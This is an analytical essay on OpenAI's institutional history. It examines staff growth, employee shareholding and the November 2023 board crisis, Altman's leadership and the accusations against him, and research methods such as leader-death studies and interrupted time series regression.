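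There are also less flattering reasons to call for a slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that when Altman told staff that month he was considering a voluntary pause with rivals, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company already turning customers away would have lost less from a joint pause. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

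OpenAI still sees benefits in competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Without a penalty, a company that expected to gain by going first would still have reason to do so.

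## The growth of the staff and the power of employees who own shares

In 2026, OpenAI responded to Anthropic in part by planning to nearly double its staff within the year. Growth on this scale could have changed the company's conduct in two ways. First, size itself may change an organisation, because thousands of people cannot work together as a hundred did. Second, OpenAI's employees own shares, so they gain money when the company grows and may push it to grow faster. Only the first effect would apply to a charity that expanded as quickly, because its staff would not own shares in it.

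### How many people work at OpenAI

OpenAI put its staff at around 100 in March 2019. It had 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). The best figures for the next two years come from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025. He said the company had "a little over 1,000 people" when he joined and over 3,000 a year later (quoted in Gizmodo, *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*). The Financial Times reported about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and a target of about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*).

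| Date | Staff | Previous transition | Share who could have been there for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | about 100 | none | |
| November 2023 | 770 | March 2019 | 13% |
| May 2024 | just over 1,000 | November 2023 | 77% |
| June 2025 | over 3,000 | November 2023 | 26% |
| October 2025 | about 3,600 (estimate) | November 2023 | 21% |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | October 2025 | 80% |
| End of 2026 | about 8,000 (plan) | October 2025 | 45% |

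The percentages are upper limits because they assume nobody left between the two dates. The headcount for October 2025 assumes steady growth between June 2025 and March 2026.

Published estimates for 2024 and 2025 conflict widely, probably in part because they refer to different dates. A staff that triples in a year grows by about 73 percent every six months, so two correct figures for "2025" could be far apart. French-Owen worked at the company and dated his figures, which are also consistent with his statement that he was in the top 30 percent by length of service when he left. If about 1,000 of the 3,000 employees had arrived before him, he would have been just outside the top third, and a few departures among them would have moved him up to about 30 percent. The figures for 2026 are weaker because they come from two people whom the Financial Times did not name, and the larger one is only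 a plan.

At least 87 percent of the people working at OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman had joined since it became a capped-profit company. By the time of the recapitalisation, about four in five employees had not worked there when he was dismissed. Comparing OpenAI before and after a legal change therefore also means comparing two largely different groups of people.

### Tripling in a year

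In *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, Tangermann quotes French-Owen as writing that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly." French-Owen's examples included communication, reporting lines, hiring and how the company released products. Nearly all of OpenAI's leaders were doing drastically different jobs from two or three years before.

By French-Owen's account, OpenAI largely avoided the slowdown that usually comes when a growing company adds managers and approvals. When he asked for the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him it did not exist. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, a coding assistant, were circulating before OpenAI chose to launch it. His team then released it after seven weeks of late nights and weekends. The team that planned to do the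 work generally made the technical decisions.

An organisation like this could release products before anyone had looked at them as a whole. French-Owen regularly read about OpenAI's plans in the press before the company had announced them internally. But growth did not create this problem, since the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter in 2022, when the staff was much smaller.

French-Owen thought it remarkable that so large a company could still change direction "on a dime". On his account, OpenAI stayed fast despite its growth, so size is a poor explanation for the pace of releases. It may have stayed fast partly because of the people it hired. According to Hasnain, in *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen saw a "very significant Meta → OpenAI pipeline" among engineers and thought OpenAI resembled early Meta, with a hugely popular app and a desire to move quickly.

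French-Owen also saw more safety work on practical risks, such as self-harm, abuse and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI that seeks power. That could reflect a change in staff, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also has more practical problems. He is one engineer who spent a year at OpenAI, and he could not compare it with the OpenAI of 2019.

### Newcomers, product teams and departures

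"Growth" covers at least three mechanisms, which leave different traces.

Newcomers can outnumber the founding group and change the typical employee's interests, even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people has 30 safety researchers, then hires another 900 people, 30 of whom work on safety. The number of safety researchers doubles to 60, but their share of the staff falls from 30 percent to 6 percent. Something like this happened at OpenAI after it released ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reported in May that hundreds of people had joined, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. By September, only three of the original team of 11 remained, and one of them, Greg Brockman, was on sabbatical (Fortune, 2024).

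Dilution affects OpenAI's conduct only if ordinary employees influence its decisions. French-Owen's account suggests that they do, at least when the company decides what to build. They have less say over whether to release it, and the people who make release decisions have changed much less than the staff as a whole.

Specialised product teams could change a company even if every newcomer shared the founders' values. Someone hired to sell business licences will spend the day doing that, however much they worry about AGI. OpenAI had no such jobs in 2019. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reports that French-Owen compared the company's early days to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and said that OpenAI's scientists had "accidentally" produced a viral consumer app. Engineers then organised much of the company's code around chat messages and conversations.

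The flattering update of April 2025 shows how specialisation can lead staff to judge the same product differently. One team looked after ChatGPT's tone and thought the new version went too far, while other staff had figures suggesting that users would return more often. A laboratory of 100 would probably not have had separate people for each job. But which group prevailed depended on OpenAI's managers rather than on the company's size. The managers set the targets and chose the version that did well on them, so the teams were carrying out the managers' priority.

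Selective departure means that people with particular views leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within several months. By October 2024 the company had about 1,700 employees, more than twice as many as when the board dismissed Altman. If OpenAI had replaced none of the safety staff who left, the share of employees working on safety would have fallen by more than three quarters, with the departures and the company's growth contributing about equally.

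Departures can also result from changes in a company's conduct. A researcher named Campbell left in late 2024 after OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported that changes at the company had troubled her. Jan Leike had complained about his team's missing compute well before he resigned. He was also still at OpenAI when testers squeezed the safety checks on GPT-4o into one week, so his departure cannot explain that. The departures seem instead to have amplified the change. OpenAI gave safety less priority than some researchers wanted, and after they left, fewer people remained to object the next time.

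### Employees as owners

OpenAI's first programmers took significant pay cuts to work at what Altman told them would remain a pure nonprofit, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company that could offer staff what OpenAI called "startup-like equity".

The awards have since become very large. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year and recorded £87.3 million in wages and £168 million in share-based pay. That is nearly £2 in shares for every £1 in wages. The subsidiary is a small part of the company and may not be typical, but employees paid this way have an obvious interest in OpenAI's value.

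*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, bases a theory of OpenAI's change on this interest. It starts from an idea that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a higher price for a company's shares and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution, but one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so they do not feel responsible and accept the offer. Directors who want to keep control will therefore raise profits in the same way before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales propose taking power away from shareholders, for instance by giving it to a board like that of a charitable foundation.

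OpenAI had such a board, but the chapter argues that it guarded against the wrong people. Young companies are short of cash, so they pay scarce employees and suppliers in shares. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any investor, but they have much more power, because the company cannot operate if they withdraw their labour or computers.

Shares also change how much risk employees will accept. Suppose a launch has a 60 percent chance of doubling a company's value and a 40 percent chance of ruining it. Someone paid only in salary gains nothing if it succeeds and may lose their job if it fails. But $1 million in shares would be worth $1.2 million on average after the launch, and a good AI researcher who lost their job could find another quickly. These numbers are invented, but according to the chapter, OpenAI's employees can be expected to favour profitable risks for this reason.

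Employees who own shares have had a lot to gain. OpenAI was valued at $29 billion in early 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024, when employees sold shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm. That is a gain of about 176 percent, not the nearly 300 percent the chapter gives. By November 2026 investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is 43 times the early 2023 figure, although the value of each share rose by less because OpenAI issued many new ones.

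Wealth may not always make employees favour growth. OpenAI has moved towards letting staff sell shares more often. Employees have reason to want a high price before each sale, but those who have already sold millions of dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle.

### How the staff reversed Altman's removal

The chapter's main evidence is the crisis of November 2023, which Fried and Reiter describe day by day. The board dismissed Altman on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. Brockman, who lost his place as chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public. Over the weekend Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered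 that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and promised jobs to OpenAI's other employees. On Monday 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed him, also signed. Two days later the board agreed to bring Altman back.

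The employees' financial interest fits these events well. They had been about to sell shares, but after the dismissal outside investors began pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero. Employees could expect the sale to go ahead, as it did three months later, if the letter worked, and they could go to Microsoft if it didn't.

However, Microsoft's offer also weakens the letter as evidence of what employees wanted. They risked little by signing, so even a mild preference for Altman, or a wish not to stand out, could have been enough. The 91 percent signing rate also doesn't clearly show that shares were the motive. Someone who had joined in 2019 probably owned far more shares than someone who had joined that autumn, yet both groups must have signed in large numbers, because only 70 people did not. Comparing the holdings of those 70 with everyone else's would provide much better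 evidence.

Another, simpler explanation is that the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, as described in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Employees who saw no good reason for the dismissal could easily think that the board was wrecking their company. Miles Brundage, who worked on preparing for AGI, was among the first to sign, though he left OpenAI within a year. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened.

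Whatever their motives, the employees had the power to overrule the board, but they shared that power with Microsoft. If Microsoft had not offered them jobs, 700 people would have had to find new work at once. Microsoft needed them too, because Altman would otherwise have had no research staff to lead there. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman had said months earlier that losing access to them would effectively paralyse the company.

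OpenAI's legal rules were little help to the directors. Employees had signed an agreement putting the Charter before their own stake in the company, but it could not stop them from resigning. OpenAI had foreseen conflicts of interest on the board, but not one involving nearly all its employees.

### Did the directors make things worse?

Fried and Reiter argue that a nonprofit board in control of a company can do too much, not just too little as skeptics usually expect, because directors who answer to nobody can damage both the investors and their own mission. They call this "double trouble". Their only example besides OpenAI is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors announced that the company would stop selling in Israel, over the objections of its owner, Unilever. After a long fight, Unilever gave the Israeli seller permanent rights to the product, the opposite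 of what the directors wanted.

OpenAI's directors seem to have dismissed Altman at least partly over safety concerns. Five days later he was back and most of them were leaving. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left and started rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

There is a fairly strong case that the crisis harmed OpenAI's mission. Altman's return only undid his dismissal, but the loss of the directors left OpenAI with a board less focused on safety. The later departures are harder to attribute to the crisis, because the dispute over computing power might have driven some researchers out anyway. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened Sutskever's and Murati's exits.

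Investors came close to losing everything in the crisis but were not harmed. The share sale of February 2024 valued the company at nearly three times its price a year earlier. So far, the crisis has turned out much better for the investors than for the mission.

Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to people with money at stake would have provoked such a crisis. The Harvard chapter argues nearly the opposite, that the board was too weak against employees and suppliers who wanted profit. Both can be right about 2023, because the directors had enough power to dismiss a chief executive but not enough support to make the decision last. The 2025 recapitalisation left that balance largely unchanged. The nonprofit's directors stayed in control and employees could still leave, though there was no longer a cap on what their shares could earn.

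### What employees could do before they had shares

Employees had already forced OpenAI's leaders to retreat in 2017, when they had no shares to protect. That year, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Brockman came up with what became known as the "countries plan", in which OpenAI would seek money from rival governments, including those of China and Russia. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the New Yorker that the aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which any country that refused to pay would fear falling behind the others.

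Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor. Then several employees talked about quitting, and OpenAI abandoned the plan later that month. Hedley, an ethics adviser at the time, thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan, but the New Yorker's account also draws on documents from the time.

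In 2017, employees' threats to resign stopped a reckless plan to raise money, and in 2023 such threats helped defeat a board that was trying to restrain the company. Employees had this power both times because OpenAI could not easily replace them. Owning shares cannot have created that power, but it may have changed how they used it. The two events are too different to show whether it did, since the first concerned a plan that many people would find alarming and the second concerned a popular chief executive.

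Employees have continued to object to risky decisions even though they own valuable shares. Some complained that the tests of GPT-4o were rushed, and staff warned about the flattering version of ChatGPT before its release. The superstakeholder argument predicts that employees will support growth when the whole company's value is at risk, as it was in 2023. It applies much less to everyday decisions, because one release hardly affects an employee's wealth.

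Employee ownership also depended on corporate form. A nonprofit could not have given its staff shares, so the 2019 structure created the interest that, according to the chapter, weakened it four years later. In that account, the legal change gave employees a stake and therefore a reason to defend the company's value, and their revolt helped to replace the directors. This is an effect of corporate form, but it worked through employees rather than through outside investors, as in the usual story.

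It is also only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had reasons to offer shares. It was competing for researchers with companies that could pay far more than a charity. If it had stayed a pure nonprofit, it might have avoided creating superstakeholders but lost much of its staff to Google.

The most important effect of OpenAI's growth may be that it weakened employees who wanted to slow the organization down. In 2017 a few people could stop a plan by talking about leaving. OpenAI kept growing in 2024 even though around half its safety researchers left. With thousands of employees, it could carry on after losing a determined minority, but not after losing nearly everyone at once.

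## The same leaders throughout

Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and has held the job ever since, apart from five days in November 2023. Few of the company's employees in 2026 have worked there under anyone else. Some of the people who worked most closely with him think he is the main reason the company changed. Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic, wrote in private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the notes in April 2026, in the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. If Amodei is right, restoring OpenAI's old legal form would do little good while Altman stayed.

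### Amodei and the promise to help a rival

Amodei's main grievance concerned the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival, the "merge-and-assist" clause. Altman had agreed to preserve it during the negotiations with Microsoft in 2019, but in June Amodei found that the contract would let Microsoft block any merger. A Microsoft executive later testified about the company's right of approval, so the provision clearly existed. The only dispute is over whether Altman denied that it did, and he says he doesn't remember the exchange.

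Some months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, brought in the executive, who denied saying it. A person briefed on the meeting said that Altman then denied having told them that. Altman says he accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". The siblings both left OpenAI in 2020.

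Amodei was not neutral, and he now runs OpenAI's strongest rival. He had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, according to a memo by Ilya Sutskever that lawyers read out in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

The New Yorker also described a dispute over the creation of the capped-profit company. Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are right, the minutes conceal a director's opposition to the new legal form, which would be a serious failure of governance. It would still be weak evidence against Altman,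 because the only person the article connects with the change to the record is a lawyer for the board, who warned that a dissenting vote might invite investigation.

### The case for dismissing Altman

Before the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever sent three of its directors a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email and left Altman out because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. In 2025 he told a lawyer that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination."

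The memo was long but poorly checked. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever said it "didn't occur to me" to check her stories with the other people in them. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

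Murati herself has since testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever stood by his accusation at the same trial, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. He had little financial reason to attack Altman, because he still owns part of OpenAI and thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees.

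The directors gave broader reasons, saying publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner testified that there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In one example from the New Yorker, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, another director, as she left a board meeting whether she knew that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Although Microsoft made the release, the directors could hardly supervise safety reviews if nobody told them when one was missed.

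Altman rejects the accusations. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings," said "I was not trying to deceive the board," and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses against Altman, Altman said he was unaware of what they had said but did not agree. Sutskever accepts part of the criticism of the board, calling the process rushed and blaming the directors' inexperience. People on a call after the dismissal told the New Yorker that when the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this.

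After Altman's return, new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 they announced that his conduct had not required his removal, but the firm produced no written report. Altman says he believes every director who joined afterwards received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow and Marantz that this was "an absolute, outright lie". Without a report, outsiders cannot tell how carefully the investigators examined the complaints of the directors who had removed him.

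Sworn testimony from four senior colleagues is substantial evidence about how Altman dealt with people. It is less direct evidence about why OpenAI publishes less or tests its models more quickly, because an evasive manager could still run a cautious laboratory. But directors cannot object to decisions they do not know about, so the accusations help to explain why the board restrained OpenAI so little. They don't explain why Altman wanted to move fast.

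### A plan that never changed

A more favourable account of the same leaders is that they settled on a plan early and kept to it. They would build ever larger models, because larger models worked better. They would also release each model before building a much more powerful one, so that people could find its flaws and get used to it while the risks were small. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. If a laboratory kept everything private until it had built AGI, the public would get no practice with weaker systems.

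Much of what critics see as a change fits this plan. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, then sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could cut off customers who misused the model. It launched ChatGPT as a research preview. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) said the company remained "focused on the same core" of frontier research, and that having hundreds of millions of users made the research better. Taking investment and selling products also fit the plan, because OpenAI needed the money to pay for larger models. The leaders had stated their ambition openly in the 2018 Charter and the 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company.

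The evidence is stronger for the leaders' commitment to scale than for their commitment to gradual release. OpenAI spent one week on safety tests for GPT-4o, which fits poorly with giving people time to adjust, and it reached ChatGPT's enormous audience by accident. The leaders were not always open either, since they had privately discussed publishing less from early on. In February 2024 many employees learned only from the news that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a computer chip venture. Altman told staff that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Jan Leike, who led one of them, asked him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the venture.

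The Charter's merge-and-assist clause should be a good test of this account, because OpenAI would have to give up a lot to keep that public commitment. In June 2025 Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz thought this was arguably the moment when the Charter called for OpenAI to stop competing, but OpenAI kept competing. A defender could answer that the promise applied only if a safety-conscious rival was about to reach AGI first, and that Altman may have believed OpenAI was ahead. This defence is reasonable, but it would let the leading company race for as long as it stayed ahead.

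### Why the same leader could produce different conduct

Altman's influence, good or bad, cannot by itself explain how OpenAI changed. He was chief executive both when testers had six months to examine GPT-4 and when they had only days to examine later models.

Suppose a chief executive wants to test a new model for two weeks, the board wants ten, and they compromise according to how much power each has. If the chief executive has a quarter of the power, they test for eight weeks. If he has three quarters, they test for four, although nobody has changed their mind. But if he had also wanted ten weeks, the shift in power would have made no difference. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the change was due to the leader and what percentage to the rules, since each had an effect only because of the other.

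The history of Altman's dismissal suggests that OpenAI's legal rules were not the most important check on him, though weaker rules could still give more room to a leader who had always wanted to go faster. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not been feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Four directors then voted Altman out. OpenAI's legal form was the same throughout, so the change in who sat on the board made the dismissal possible.

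The board's membership then changed in Altman's favour. Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors put OpenAI under more pressure to deliver returns to investors, and that another dramatic dismissal is unlikely. That is a columnist's judgement, but it fits what happened to the directors who tried to remove Altman. The nonprofit's formal powers restrain him only if he expects someone to use them.

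One early check on Altman had no legal basis. He agreed to resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. Brockman says Altman made the offer informally and unprompted, and that he and Sutskever objected to it. Other directors were alarmed when they found out, because their chief executive had in effect appointed a private board. The agreement did not help Sutskever in 2023, because Brockman sided with Altman.

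Larger stakes could also make the same leader matter more, even if every check stayed in place. Not telling the board about a product launch would have done little harm in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to launch. Three years later, it meant that the directors didn't know beforehand about the launch of ChatGPT. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theoretical reason for a similar effect. Managers have limited attention, and in a complex business they direct it in ways that magnify small differences in their skills. Altman's strengths and blind spots could therefore have shaped OpenAI more as it grew more complicated, although nobody has tested this theory on OpenAI.

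### How much of the leadership stayed

"The same leaders" is also only partly true.

| | March 2019 | Early November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Sam Altman | Sam Altman |
| Chair of the nonprofit's board | Greg Brockman | Greg Brockman | Bret Taylor |
| Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever | Ilya Sutskever | Jakub Pachocki |
| Chief technology officer | Greg Brockman | Mira Murati | not filled after Murati left |
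| Directors who were on the board in March 2019 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 11 |

In March 2025, heise online's *All about global growth* reported the decision to leave Murati's post empty. The table shows strong continuity in leadership until the 2023 crisis and much less afterwards. Essentially only Altman and Brockman stayed the whole time.

Even Brockman's influence has varied. He lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, and took a break in 2024, according to Сизов (2026), in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*. By August 2026 the infrastructure and product teams reported to him. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited The Verge's report that Altman was still chief executive but Brockman ran daily operations. If OpenAI's conduct depends on who makes everyday decisions, Brockman may explain more of it in 2026 than Altman does.

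Many other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. The heads of ethics and safety systems also left, as did a former leader of the company's safety teams. Brockman presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus, while an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was finally clearing out underperforming leaders. According to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), OpenAI replaced the head of safety with an executive responsible for both research and safety. This could give safety staff more influence over research, but it could also let one person settle conflicts between the two with no one required to argue for safety.

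This turnover is consistent with the view that Altman explains OpenAI's course. A chief executive who stays has a large say in who replaces the people who leave, and several of those who left had opposed him. The timing of his appointment is a bigger problem for that view. Altman co-founded OpenAI but became its chief executive in 2019, the year it created its capped-profit company, so comparing OpenAI before and after that year cannot separate the effect of his leadership from that of the new legal form.

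Altman's stated views have also changed. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity simply because it did not care about people. In the June 2025 post about the takeoff, he wrote cheerfully that "We'll all get better stuff," and by the autumn of 2026 he was calling for AI companies to slow down. Either his beliefs changed or he chose to emphasise different things. In both cases, knowing that Altman was in charge would not have been enough to predict OpenAI's stance on regulation.

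### Studies of leaders who died or changed jobs

A leader's effect is hard to judge because organisations often change leaders when something is already going wrong. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, which may be a response to conditions in the country. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared average economic growth in the five years before and after each death, leaving out the year of the death.

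Growth fluctuates whoever is in power, so Jones and Olken asked whether it changed by more than usual after a death. They calculated a ratio, J, which compares the variance of these changes (a measure of how widely they spread) with its normal level. If leaders have no effect, J should be about 1. If they do, and each new leader is no more like the last than chance would make them, then

J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

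Here T is the number of years in each period, σ is the normal variation in a country's yearly growth, and θ is the effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation, or a typical amount, better than average. They found J was 1.312. With T at 5 years and σ at 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

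The effect came from autocrats, for whom it was about 2.1 points a year. It was especially strong where no political parties or legislature restrained them. Jones and Olken found no effect for democratic leaders, but the sample included few of them and the test could have missed a modest effect. As a check, they treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

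These results support the idea that a leader matters more where checks are weak. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost zero, so the results do not suggest that removing a powerful leader generally helps. A country is also very different from a company, whose leader faces competitors, investors and staff who can leave.

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If a company borrows more while a manager is there, and the manager's next company also starts to borrow more, the manager is probably part of the reason. This method separates a manager's habits from the lasting features of each company.

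Bertrand and Schoar first measured how much of the variation in companies' decisions the companies' own characteristics explained. When they added the managers' identities, they could explain, on average, more than four additional percentage points of the variation. Managers made the most difference to acquisitions, diversification, dividends, interest costs and cost-cutting. Those who bought more companies also tended to spend less on research and development. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo later used the same method in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020) and found that managers also affect a company's exposure to market-wide risks.

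Bertrand and Schoar gave two reasons why a leader's style can show up in a company's decisions. A manager may impose it on a company that has too little control over him, or the board may have hired him because it wanted that style. The accusations against Altman fit the first explanation, but OpenAI's early history also fits the second, with the founders choosing a leader to suit their plan. In 2017, while the founders were still arguing over who should run the company, Sutskever was already asking for far more computing power. During those negotiations he and Brockman told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. They accepted him anyway, perhaps because they needed someone who could raise a great deal of money.

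Applying this method to Altman would mean comparing OpenAI with another organisation he ran, most obviously Y Combinator, an investor in young companies that he led before OpenAI. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, including creating chaos and starting many new projects. If true, that would suggest he took the same style from one job to the next. But Sutskever heard the story from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disputes the New Yorker's account of how Altman left.

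### Five days without Altman

Altman's absence in November 2023 is a poor test of what OpenAI would do without him. Jones and Olken studied accidents and excluded assassinations, and Altman's dismissal was more like an assassination because the directors removed him over how he was running the company. His absence was also too short. Jones and Olken compared five-year periods, but Altman was gone for five days, and OpenAI could not have developed and tested a model in that time under any leader. Almost everything the company did that week was a response to the dismissal.

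In the spring of 2026 Simo, who ran the division that turned OpenAI's research into products, took sick leave, and Brockman took over her product work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. This less famous absence comes closer to a good test of a leader's influence, because its timing was probably unrelated to OpenAI's decisions. But Altman stayed in charge and was cutting expensive side projects that year, so even a clear change in products after her leave began could have other causes.

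The five days at least show what the directors were willing to consider without Altman. That weekend Toner told them about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take charge. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it and was very unhappy about the idea, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and seemed excited, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Microsoft might have blocked a merger anyway, under the provision that Dario Amodei had objected to in 2019. The directors already had the same legal powers a week earlier, but a merger that put Anthropic's leaders in charge became a serious possibility only after they removed Altman.

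## What a before-and-after comparison can show

People who blame OpenAI's conduct on its corporate form disagree with those who blame something else, first of all about when that conduct changed. If the form matters, conduct should change when the form does. This is hard to check, even though the dates of the legal changes and most product launches are public, because OpenAI has done so much in so few years that almost any legal change happened close to some change in conduct.

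### What an interrupted time series needs

The standard way to test whether something changed on a given date is an interrupted time series. A researcher measures the same thing at regular intervals, works out the trend before the date, extends it past the date and compares it with what happened. The extended trend is an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They had monthly figures for hospital admissions with acute heart problems, covering 36 months before the ban and 23 months after it. After the ban, admissions were 11 percent lower than the earlier months predicted. The general formula is

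Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

Y is the measure in month t, t₀ is the month of the change, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the sudden jump at the change, and β₃ is how much steeper or flatter the trend then becomes. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) corrected their original formula, which had t in place of t − t₀. With t, β₂ would have measured the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the series instead of at the change.

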